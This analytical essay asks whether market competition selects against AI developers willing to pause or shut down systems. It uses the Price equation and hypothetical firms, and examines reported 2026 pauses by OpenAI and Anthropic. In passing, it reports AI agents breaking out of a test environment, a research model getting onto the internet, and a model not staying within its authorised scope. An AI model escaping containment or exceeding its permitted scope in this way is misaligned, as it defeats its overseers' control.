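# Does competition weed out those willing to shut down their AI systems?

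## The argument that competition favours those who keep AI running

Companies and governments that build or use artificial intelligence sometimes halt the training of a new model, withdraw a product, or switch off a running system, usually because somebody has seen a sign of danger. They lose time and money by stopping, while a rival that ignores the same sign does not. Since about 2023, several AI safety researchers have worried that this competition favours whoever is least willing to stop. In the extreme case, customers, capital and political influence would shift to those groups until decisions about dangerous systems were made by the people least likely to switch them off.

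People in the industry reason similarly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition accepting that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

### Five premises and two firms

An actor's willingness to stop is the probability that it stops when it has a given warning of danger. The argument about competition goes through only if all of the following hold:

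1. Actors differ in their willingness to stop.
2. Stopping costs an actor market share or influence.
3. The loss lasts, even after the actor resumes.
4. Actors that lose share also lose a say in decisions about AI.
5. Nothing makes the remaining actors more willing to stop.

Suppose that two firms, Alder and Birch, sell AI systems that set drug doses in hospitals, and that each has half the market. When a credible report appears that such systems sometimes misjudge a dose, Alder switches its system off nine times in ten and Birch one time in ten. After the first report, Alder switches its system off for a month and Birch keeps its own running. A fifth of Alder's customers move to Birch because a hospital can't wait a month, and half of those later return, leaving Alder with 45% of the market. After a second report, the same thing happens and Alder's share falls to 40.5%.

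The chance that any given hospital's system will be shut down at the next warning has fallen from 50% to about 42%, weighting each firm's willingness to stop by its market share, even though neither firm has changed its mind. Birch, now the larger firm, sends more people to the committee that writes the industry's safety standard, and the standard starts to resemble Birch's existing practice. The number of warnings it takes before Alder hardly matters can be calculated.

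Objections to the argument change some part of this story. If a regulator orders both firms to switch off in response to the same report, their difference in willingness no longer affects what they do, and Birch gains nothing. If Birch's system injures patients and the damages exceed what it earned from Alder's customers, stopping would have been cheaper. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, says more generally that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety. One anonymous comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, says developers will want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident because the public and regulators would turn on them.

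Opinions differ most on whether the loss lasts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that those who hold back become obsolete, since network effects, data and scarce talent all favour whoever moves first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the advantage of moving first vary. In its model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, a mutual pause becomes stable as the winner's advantage shrinks. Moderate doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all also makes pausing rational in more cases. In the hospital story, a smaller winner's advantage would mean that all of Alder's customers come back.

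A firm's influence also doesn't always depend on its market share. If the standards committee gives each firm one vote, or a health ministry makes the decision, Alder can lose customers without losing influence.

The remaining premise is that nothing makes Birch more willing to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most careful reason to doubt it. In its model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (a race), while a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (among strategies that depend only on the current state of play). At medium risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, and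 at high risk only holding back is. A firm can even gain by pausing alone, because its rival would also lose its profits in a disaster and so has its own reason to slow down.

This is a real weakness in the argument, but a smaller one than it looks. The objection needs a disaster that ruins both firms, and an overdose at one of Birch's hospitals doesn't bankrupt Alder. It is also weaker when firms can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a lag. Their model also assumes that both firms face the same risk and know it, so it leaves out the more worrying case, in which Birch doesn't believe the warning.

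### Selection and adaptation

Alder kept its principles and shrank. This is selection, a change in who holds share or power because some actors grow and others shrink. If Alder had instead lowered its standard for fear of losing customers, that would have been adaptation, in which the same actors change what they do because they fear losing or have learned something.

The distinction can be exact. Let $s_i$ be a firm's share and $q_i$ its willingness to stop, and let primes mark the later values. The change in the market's average willingness $Q$ is then

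$$\Delta Q = \sum_i (s_i' - s_i)\,q_i \;+\; \sum_i s_i'\,(q_i' - q_i)$$

where the sum over changing shares measures selection and the sum over changing willingness measures adaptation. For Alder and Birch the whole fall, 7.6 percentage points, is selection. But if Alder had never stopped at all, and had merely cut its willingness from 90% to about 75% out of nerves, the average would have landed on the same 42%. An observer who looked only at how often systems went off could not tell the two histories apart.

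Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, provides a real case. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated its 2023 public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The original policy required the company to pause if it could not get those safeguards ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten version. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the commitments it abandoned included one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

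Anthropic's reason in the new text is close to the argument about Alder and Birch. If one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes in the same passage that this situation has not yet arisen.

So competition has not weeded Anthropic out. It is still a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, and by its own account it adapted by changing the pledge because it expected a loss. OpenAI also changed its form and carried on. *The Tragedy of Productivity* attributes its move from non-profit to "capped-profit" company and then to public benefit corporation to the same pressure. A weaker pledge also does not necessarily mean that a developer is less willing to stop. Only conduct can show that, and OpenAI did pause training in the summer of 2026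 after its agents broke out of a test environment.

The difference between adaptation and selection matters most for what would help. If Anthropic had a credible assurance that its rivals would pause too, it could restore its old pledge immediately, with its staff, models and standing intact. The same assurance would do little for a cautious firm that has already shrunk to 3% of its market. Fear can also be mistaken. If good measurements showed that the penalty for stopping (the share, revenue or influence an actor loses because it stopped, after any recovery) was small, a frightened firm would have reason to change course, but a firm that had already lost its customers would still be without them. However, adaptation is much faster than selection and can spread through a whole industry before anyone has stopped anything.

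### Pause, withdrawal and shutdown

The penalty depends on what the actor stops. A pause is a temporary halt to training, testing or internal use of a model. Customers notice nothing at first, but the developer may lose ground later if its next model comes out after its rivals' models. A withdrawal takes a released product or service away from customers, so revenue can fall the same day and every customer has a reason to try a competitor. A shutdown switches off a running system, and much of the harm falls on whoever was relying on it. For example, a hospital that used the system to set doses would have to set them by hand again, which it can do only if it still employs pharmacists who know how.

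Different kinds of stop also reduce risk by different amounts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities already above the safety threshold go on generating risk during a pause. A developer that pauses training while last year's model still runs in ten thousand offices does not reduce the danger from that model. For both reasons, evidence about one kind of stop is a poor guide to another. A two-week pause that did a laboratory little harm, for example, is poor evidence about switching off software that runs a power grid.

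### Where the argument comes from

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, developed the evolutionary version of this argument. He took three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three. In his example most relevant to shutdown, one AI is easy to deactivate and another is so involved in daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second persists.

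This is nearly a truism, but it assumes that buyers choosing between the two don't care about the off switch, and a hospital well might. The claim that companies and countries resisting the spread of AI "will simply be outcompeted" appears in a story that Hendrycks himself labels fictional and speculative. To support his view that competition has already eroded safety, he cites the move from Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program whose rules people could inspect, to deep learning systems that nobody fully understands. That move is evidence about which designs spread, but it doesn't show a cautious company losing ground to a careless one.

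Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology counts against his argument when applied to firms. Internet Explorer lost to Google's Chrome and disappeared, but Microsoft adapted by moving to another browser, Edge, which now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Hendrycks also grants that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competitive struggle altogether.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument from AI systems to institutions. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. Nobody holds out against the pressure to replace people, because those who resist eventually lose their place to competitors who don't. The paper's main addition is an account of how economic power becomes political influence. Companies that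 profit from automation can spend the profits on shaping policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and so earn still more. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least control.

The tobacco precedent makes that mechanism believable. There is much less evidence for the displacement itself. Kulveit and colleagues think that firms with strict human oversight would "likely" fall far behind, but the books they cite there bear on how well AI can make decisions, not on what happened to firms that kept people in charge. They also cite earlier work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. He argues that competition constrains outcomes at large scale even though anyone can "temporarily" choose otherwise, but a temporary refusal would still be very valuable if it lasted fifty years.

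Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, repeat that competitors will outpace those who refuse to rely on AI, and add that this reliance becomes hard to reverse. Once AI-run operations set the pace, they argue, everyone needs more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and shutting the AI down becomes more and more disruptive until, as with a power grid, nobody can tolerate the disruption.

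This argument is different from the one about Alder and Birch, though people often confuse the two. It applies even if actors don't differ. Two equally cautious firms whose hospitals had all dismissed their pharmacists would both hesitate to switch off their AI, without any selection between them. The argument requires that nobody keeps a fallback, whether trained staff or a second supplier. The text assumes this for the economy at large but doesn't show it in any one industry.

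Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium between states because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify that the other had complied. But they also hold that states can already deter a rival's bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, a state that refuses to stop risks sabotage, which contradicts the premise that nothing makes the remaining actors more willing to stop.

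Most of the claims in these three texts concern actors that decline to adopt AI or insist on year-round human oversight. A firm that uses AI as heavily as its rivals but switches it off for two weeks after a warning is probably at less of a disadvantage. Even if those who refuse AI lose, the claim that those who sometimes stop it also lose needs separate evidence.

### Questions for a particular case

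*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that anyone who claims competition has any of the effects described in the premises above needs to show that it has them in the particular market or rivalry being discussed. That means answering the following questions.

1. How far apart are the actors in their willingness to stop, how often do warnings come, and how many stops would it take to shift the market's average noticeably?
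2. If a developer paused, what did the pause cost it in releases, revenue and position?
3. After a withdrawal, what fraction of the customers came back, and how soon?
4. Do firms that fall behind leave the market, or do they survive and copy the leader?
5. Do organisations that go without AI actually do worse than those that use it?
6. What does an actor pay, in damages and insurance, for keeping a suspect system running?
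7. Do customers and staff move towards the cautious firm, and in numbers that matter?
8. Does the danger depend on the average actor or on the least careful one, and what does adding another rival do?
9. Who inside a developer can order a stop, and do they keep that power once a stop becomes expensive?
10. Does a state that holds back lose standing to states that don't?
11. How long have societies managed to refuse a useful technology, and what ended the refusal?
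12. After a failure that everyone can see, do the actors who kept going become more willing to stop?

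## Calculating how fast a market turns against caution

A market's average willingness to stop falls quickly if its firms differ a lot in that willingness and the careless ones grow much faster. George Price found an exact formula for how selection changes an average. In *Selection and Covariance* (1970), he applied it to genes but presented it as part of a treatment of selection in general. In one of his examples, students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, so the average IQ is higher among those who finish than among those who enrolled, even though no student's IQ has risen.

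### The Price equation

Let $s_i$, $q_i$ and $Q$ stand for a firm's share, its willingness to stop and the market's average willingness, as before. The firm's growth factor $g_i$ is its size at the end divided by its size at the start, so a firm that loses a tenth of its customers has a growth factor of 0.9. The share-weighted average of the growth factors is $\bar g$, the growth factor of the whole market. Then

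$$\Delta Q = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,q)}{\bar g} + \frac{E(g\,\Delta q)}{\bar g}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from start to end. The covariance, $\sum_i s_i (g_i-\bar g)(q_i-Q)$, measures selection. It is negative when firms that are more willing to stop than average also grow less than average. The expectation, $\sum_i s_i g_i \Delta q_i$, measures adaptation: it adds up how far each firm changed its own willingness, and counts firms that ended up larger more heavily.

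Because a firm's later share is $s_i g_i/\bar g$, this is the earlier formula's split between selection and adaptation, written with growth instead of later shares. Alder's first stop can serve as a check. Alder's growth factor was 0.9 and Birch's was 1.1, so the market did not grow overall. Alder's willingness was 0.4 above the average and Birch's was 0.4 below it. The covariance is ½ × (−0.1) × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 × (−0.4) = −0.04, so average willingness fell from 50% to 46%.

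Applying the equation to AI in this way is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Economists mostly use it to ask whether a country becomes more productive because its firms improve or because workers move to better firms. Holm (2014) did this for private firms in Denmark in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*. Productivity there rose by 3.4% between 1992 and 1999, and he attributed 64% of the rise to workers moving towards the more productive firms within an industry. The contribution from improvement inside firms was slightly negative. Between 2003 and 2007, improvement inside firms accounted for 83% of productivity growth.

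The result can depend on the length of the interval. When Holm compared only 2000 with 2008, selection between firms in the same industry accounted for 4.8 of the 16.8 percentage points of growth. When he added up eight yearly comparisons, it accounted for 17.2 points, more than the total. Anyone who applies the equation to AI developers should choose the interval beforehand and make it long enough to include any recovery after a developer shuts a system down.

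Holm also found that selection can have a large effect even when a trait is only weakly correlated with growth. From 2007 to 2010, the correlation between a Danish firm's productivity and its later growth was only 0.03, yet selection accounted for 83% of productivity growth. This is possible because the covariance between a trait and growth equals the slope of growth on the trait multiplied by the trait's variance, and Danish firms differed greatly in productivity.

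Willingness to stop is a probability, so its standard deviation is at most one half. If growth factors had a standard deviation of 0.3 and their correlation with willingness was −0.03, selection could lower average willingness by at most about half a percentage point. With two firms the correlation is perfect, which is why Alder and Birch's market moves so fast. A market with fifty developers, whose growth depends on price, quality and luck, would move much more slowly unless stopping were very expensive.

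New firms need a separate term, which Holm adds. An entrant that takes a tenth of the market and is as careless as Birch lowers an average of 50% to 46%, the same drop that Alder's first stop caused, even if the older firms keep their sizes relative to one another.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from the definitions of its terms, so it makes no predictions. Estimating where Alder will be in ten years requires assumptions about how stopping affects its growth.

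### Ten years of stopping once a year

Suppose that there is one warning a year, and that Alder now stops at every warning and Birch at none. They start with equal shares. Neither changes its mind, so the adaptation term is zero and the market's average willingness is simply Alder's share. Each stop costs Alder 10% of its relative size, meaning its number of customers divided by Birch's. (That is gentler than in the hospital story, where Alder's lost customers all went to Birch and the ratio fell by 18% at the first stop.)

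After $n$ years Alder's relative size is $0.9^n$ and its share is $0.9^n/(1+0.9^n)$. Its share of the market falls to 37% after five years, 26% after ten, and about 10% after 21.

Recovery, the fraction of the initial loss that Alder wins back after it resumes, greatly changes this result. If Alder wins back 80%, the yearly penalty is 2% instead of 10%. Its relative size after ten years is $0.98^{10} = 0.82$, so it still has 45% of the market, and it would need 109 years to shrink to a tenth of the market. The 80% is made up, and a real figure has to come from records of past withdrawals. But the example shows why a large drop in customers during a stop is weak evidence that the stop will matter in ten years.

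The most doubtful assumption here is that everyone's willingness stays fixed. Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, point out that firms often change in response to selection pressure, so selection and adaptation tend to push in the same direction. If Alder's willingness fell by five percentage points a year, the market's average would drop to about 23% after ten years even with 80% recovery, which is lower than if Alder's willingness stayed the same and no customer ever came back.

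*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people change course in a race like this, with 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

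Players took no less risk when the ceiling was 90% than when it was 60%. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. That claim comes from an exploratory analysis, and the main effect of race position was statistically significant only when the model included each player's first move. If developers behave like these players, though, Birch's carelessness would lower Alder's willingness before Alder had lost many customers.

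### The break-even condition

So far, ignoring warnings has not hurt Birch. We now give it a 5% chance each year of an accident, after which half its customers leave and go back to setting doses by hand. Alder, which stops at every warning, has no accidents.

Gains and losses multiply from year to year, so the way to compare the firms over a long period is to average the logarithms of their growth factors. If $r$ is recovery, these averages are

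$$\text{Alder: } \ln\big(1-0.1(1-r)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Birch: } 0.05\,\ln 0.5 = -0.0347$$

because Birch's accident-free years contribute $\ln 1 = 0$. Alder does better in the long run if

$$1-0.1(1-r) > 0.5^{0.05} = 0.966$$

which means that $r$ must exceed about 66%. Put differently, caution wins when a year's stopping costs less than 3.4% of relative size.

The logarithms matter because, over a long period, a rare large loss does more damage than its simple average suggests. A firm that loses half its customers must double in size to get back to where it was. A 5% chance each year of losing half its customers gives an average loss of 2.5% a year, and using that average instead of logarithms would put the break-even recovery at 75%.

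At 80% recovery, Alder is just above the threshold. It shrinks by 2% a year, while Birch shrinks by an average of 3.4%. At these rates, Alder would take about 28 years to go from 50% to 60% of the market.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, derived a comparable threshold for developers racing towards one very large prize. In their model an unsafe developer works $s$ times as fast as a safe one, but with probability $p$ suffers a setback and loses everything. If all developers are unsafe, the prize arrives $s$ times sooner and the winner keeps it with probability $1-p$. They would all do better by being safe if $s(1-p)$ is less than 1, or equivalently if $p$ is greater than $1-1/s$. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the threshold is a risk of about 33%.

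However, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk exceeds $1-1/(3s)$, or 78%, because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one reaches the prize first. Between 33% and 78%, developers who copy whoever is doing better end up unsafe and worse off than if they had all been safe. Alder is in an easier position than the model's safe developers, because second place in a market still earns money.

### Why the careless firm usually looks fitter

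The break-even condition describes an average over a very long time, and no market gets to live through the average. The chance that Birch has no accident in ten years is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With 80% recovery, a decade can turn out as follows:

| Accidents at Birch in ten years | Probability | Alder's share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% |
| One | 32% | 62% |
| Two or more | 9% | 77% or more |

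In most decades, then, Birch grows at Alder's expense even though Birch has the worse long-run prospects. Investors who compared the two firms' records would usually choose Birch. Alder is more likely than not to be the larger firm only from the fourteenth year on, and it may not stay independent that long.

Selection acts on actual results, not expected ones. Customers who left Alder during a stop have left, whether or not Birch was merely lucky. The growth factors in the Price equation are also actual results, so a negative covariance between growth and willingness to shut down can reflect real selection without being evidence that caution is a bad policy. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection outside biology, warns that pure chance can inflate the covariance. To correct for this, Gardner describes replacing each actual growth factor with its expected value over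 everything that might have happened. This gives a better forecast, but it requires estimating the chance of accidents that have not occurred.

The yearly risk of an accident is hard to estimate from one firm's record. Ten years without an accident is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk anywhere from zero to 26%. With 80% recovery, the long-run winner changes at a yearly risk of 2.9%. Showing that the risk is below this threshold would take about a hundred accident-free years, such as ten similar firms each observed for ten years.

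Luck can also favor the cautious firm, so one dramatic failure at a careless company doesn't prove that caution is a winning strategy. If recovery is only 50%, Alder loses in the long run, but a single accident at Birch in the first decade would still leave Alder with 54% of the market.

### False alarms and the size of the accident

If every real warning that Birch ignores leads to an accident, then one warning in twenty is real and Alder stops nineteen times for nothing for every time it has good reason. These false alarms make up nearly all of its costs. Changing one input at a time moves the break-even point as follows:

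| Change to the example | Recovery above which Alder wins in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Two warnings a year, with the same accident risk | 83% |
| One warning every two years, with the same accident risk | 33% |
| Each stop costs 20% of relative size at first | 83% |
| Accident risk of 1% a year | 93% |
| Accident risk of 10% a year | 33% |
| Accident costs 20% of customers | 89% |
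| Accident costs 75% of customers | 33% |
| Accident costs 90% of customers | Alder wins even with no recovery |

A rule of thumb explains most of the table. Alder wins in the long run if

$$n\,c\,(1-r) < -a\,\ln(1-D)$$

where $n$ is the number of stops a year, $c$ the initial loss from each, $a$ the yearly chance of an accident and $D$ the fraction of customers it costs. Doubling the number of false alarms therefore hurts Alder about as much as halving the accident risk.

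The size of the accident matters more as the loss approaches 100%. Raising the loss from 50% to 90% more than triples the right-hand side. If an accident closes Birch for good, Alder eventually wins no matter how much its stops cost, provided it is still in business.

Recovery deserves the most care of the quantities an observer can measure, particularly when it is high. Mistaking 10% recovery for 20% lowers the estimated yearly penalty only from 9% to 8%, but mistaking 80% for 90% halves it, from 2% to 1%. The accident risk matters just as much, but for most AI products observers will still have to guess it.

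Alder has more control over the number of false alarms than over any other input, because it can test a warning before switching anything off. Stopping less often helps only if Alder can tell which warnings are false. If it ignored half of its warnings at random, it would take on half of Birch's accident risk, and with 80% recovery it would shrink by an average of 2.7% a year instead of 2%.

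## Measuring what a pause costs an AI developer

Alder's loss of 10% per stop is an invented number. Real numbers are hard to find, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work on frontier models in 2026. Measuring the loss from a pause means comparing where a company ended up with where it would have been had it carried on, which nobody can observe. The public figures show no loss that anyone can attribute to a pause, but they are too rough to reveal a loss of 5%. A firm that lost 5% of its size relative to its rival every year would go from half of a two-firm market to 37% in a decade.

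### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of that run to 28 August.

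OpenAI paused frontier model training again on 20 September, after a research model got onto the internet. This time it also stopped staff from using frontier models. Both training and staff use resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

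Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release earlier in the year. In November it postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next frontier model until January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). They make up only about 2% of its workforce, but they came from the teams that build the next model.

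Most headlines were about the six-week pause, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two other restrictions that Anthropic announced the same day. The company paused the general release of new frontier models, and it now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model help with research on later ones. Of the three, the hold on releases could easily cost Anthropic the most, because customers can go elsewhere when it won't sell a model it has finished, but they can't miss one it hasn't begun to train.

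### Time lost against the lead

The simplest measure is the length of the pause divided by the company's lead over its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it when he called a six-week delay "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he put the usual gap between American frontier developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at no more than six to 12 months.

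If "a few months" means three, the pauses used up the following shares of a lead. The last column shows how much less revenue a company would have if all its sales growth were delayed by the length of the pause.

| Pause | Length | Share of a three-month lead | Revenue shortfall if all growth slipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 14 days | 15% | 6% |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | 12% | 5% |
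| Anthropic, November to January | at least 42 days | 46% | 16% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI's revenue grows at the same rate as it did from April to September. Over that period, its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $24 billion, the figure in DT Next's *High-wire act*, to about $50 billion. For Anthropic, the column assumes the 45% growth between the second and third quarters that Zvi Mowshowitz gives on his blog, thezvi.

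These percentages are only a rough guide to the size of effect to look for. They are too high if existing models keep selling during a pause, as they did in all these cases, and too low if customers sign long contracts with a rival during the pause.

The length of a pause can also be a misleading measure of lost progress. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, losing six weeks of progress in late 2026 is about the same as losing 12 weeks in late 2025. But a company keeps working during a pause. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs in August, and a run that Anthropic starts in January can use whatever its researchers learn in November and December. The finished model may therefore be less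 than six weeks late, or better than it would have been without the pause.

A delay's effect on competition also depends on how long rivals delay. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, so Anthropic's 42-day delay may have set it back only 17 days against OpenAI, though the full 42 against Google.

Some costs continue after training resumes, so an analyst who counted only the days without training would miss them. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the 20% applies only to that work, not to everything the company runs internally. If the monitoring covered a tenth of the company's internal computing, it would add 2% to the total. Even so, a permanent 2% could eventually cost more than an 11-day pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait will likewise recur with every model that advances the frontier,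 although safety research is exempt and other work can continue with the older model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

### What the companies say

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" the same day, also without a figure, and claimed in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies on thezvi that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

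Both essays propose rules that would bind the whole industry. A company that wants its rivals to accept the same limits has an obvious reason to emphasize what it has lost through its own restraint, so these statements are weak evidence of the size of the loss. They are better evidence of what executives believe, and those beliefs are enough to make a company adapt.

Anthropic wrote for a different audience in its S-1, the filing a company must make in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. The filing appeared on 26 October, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks out of roughly 300. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also concluded that Anthropic expected to lose to its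 rivals if it failed to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to build better AI.

But a prospectus only lists what might happen, and its lawyers have good reason to include dangers that never materialise. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed its next model. Either it thought a six-week delay would cost less than the filing implied, or it was more willing to bear the cost than it had told investors. Mowshowitz favours something like the second explanation. He thinks the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety to look like a normal business.

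### Revenue before and after

OpenAI's revenue stopped growing almost exactly when the second pause ended, which at first seems to show a large penalty for pausing. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, puts annualised revenue at close to $50 billion at the end of September and still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter.

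But OpenAI's growth had sped up in the third quarter, which included all of the August pause and all but the last day of the September one. The Journal's sources blame the stall largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the model that followed GPT-6, and the article doesn't mention the pauses. Mowshowitz, though, was still waiting for GPT-6.2 when he wrote about Anthropic's filing, in late October or later, so even if the model's reception explains a bad November, it can't explain much of a bad October.

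A pause could also have hurt OpenAI by weakening its products. The two interruptions to reinforcement learning could have left GPT-6.2 less polished, or the loss of GPT-6.1 could have left OpenAI selling its September model for too long. Nobody has shown that either happened. Still, an analyst can't simply adjust for model quality and treat what remains as the effect of pausing, because the adjustment might remove the effect being measured.

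OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because heavy use of GPT-6 Astra had strained its systems. Turning customers away slows revenue growth whether or not the company pauses training. A training pause might even help such a company for a while, if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

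The definition of revenue makes an even bigger difference. In late September people were quoting $70 billion for OpenAI. By October the figure was about $50 billion, and Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) attributes the gap to partners' gross revenue. Comparing the September figure with the November one would suggest that OpenAI's revenue fell 29% after a pause, when it had not fallen at all.

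Anthropic's revenue is no easier to interpret. It passed an annualised $30 billion in April and reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year. If holding back Mythos lost the company sales, growth in other sales more than made up for it. The November delay can't have affected these figures, because the delayed model would not have been on sale yet. Any effect on revenue should start around the date Anthropic would otherwise have released that model, and only Anthropic knows that date.

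The internal outlook that OpenAI missed would work as an estimate of what would have happened without a pause only if OpenAI made the forecast before 20 September and assumed no interruption. A forecast made in October would already account for the pause, and even an early one might have been too high.

### Usage share and model rankings

Usage share should be a better measure than revenue because it excludes growth shared by all developers. The Journal charted how business spending was split between OpenAI and Anthropic, using data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. According to Freedom Bunker's account of the chart, OpenAI's share was about 20% in January and nearly 60% in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September. It has since dropped to the mid-30s.

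The result depends on where the comparison starts. OpenAI's share rose between January and the end of November, a period that included two pauses, but fell by about 40% from its September peak. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the pauses. OpenAI had already fallen behind in April, months before the first pause, when Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion against OpenAI's $24 billion. OpenAI recovered within weeks of the August pause, with a popular new model. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the second pause, and Mowshowitz judged it clearly the best model available.

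A company with 50% of a two-company market would fall to 48.7% if it lost 5% of its revenue. That change would be too small to see on a chart that has swung by 40 points within a year. It would be even harder to detect in a single day's usage, which can shift because of a product launch, a public holiday or one large customer's test. OpenRouter's customers also switch suppliers unusually easily, so swings there are probably larger than those among businesses with annual contracts.

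The chart also covers only two companies, both of which paused. This limitation matters more for the argument about selection, because customers could leave both for Google without changing the split between OpenAI and Anthropic.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on a coding index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. These releases are consistent with a rival taking advantage of Anthropic's delay, but Google would probably have made them anyway. The delay also can't explain Neon's lead, because even without it, the model that Anthropic delayed would still have been in training.

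Rankings change sooner than revenue and are easy to check, but they don't show how many customers care about a difference in rank. A company can also drop from first to third because two rivals improved slightly, or stay first while its lead shrinks from six months to one.

### The share price

OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock exchange, but Heath wrote in August that if they had, it was hard not to imagine a strong market reaction to the pause. Anthropic later provided a test. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, and closed at $106.45, which added close to $200 billion to the company's value.

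Investors did not necessarily put a price of $200 billion on caution. Anthropic had been on the stock market for only 11 days, and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Index funds must buy a company's shares when the index adds it, whatever its chief executive has just published, so being added on the same day would by itself raise the share price.

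Besides a delay, Amodei's essay called for mandatory testing and a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that such rules let incumbents write the law and keep new competitors out. An investor who agreed with him would have had a financial reason to buy. The jump is evidence against the view that a listed developer's share price always falls immediately when it slows down. But it doesn't show whether the company would lose market share, because a share price reflects expected profits over many years and can rise when investors become more confident that the company will survive.

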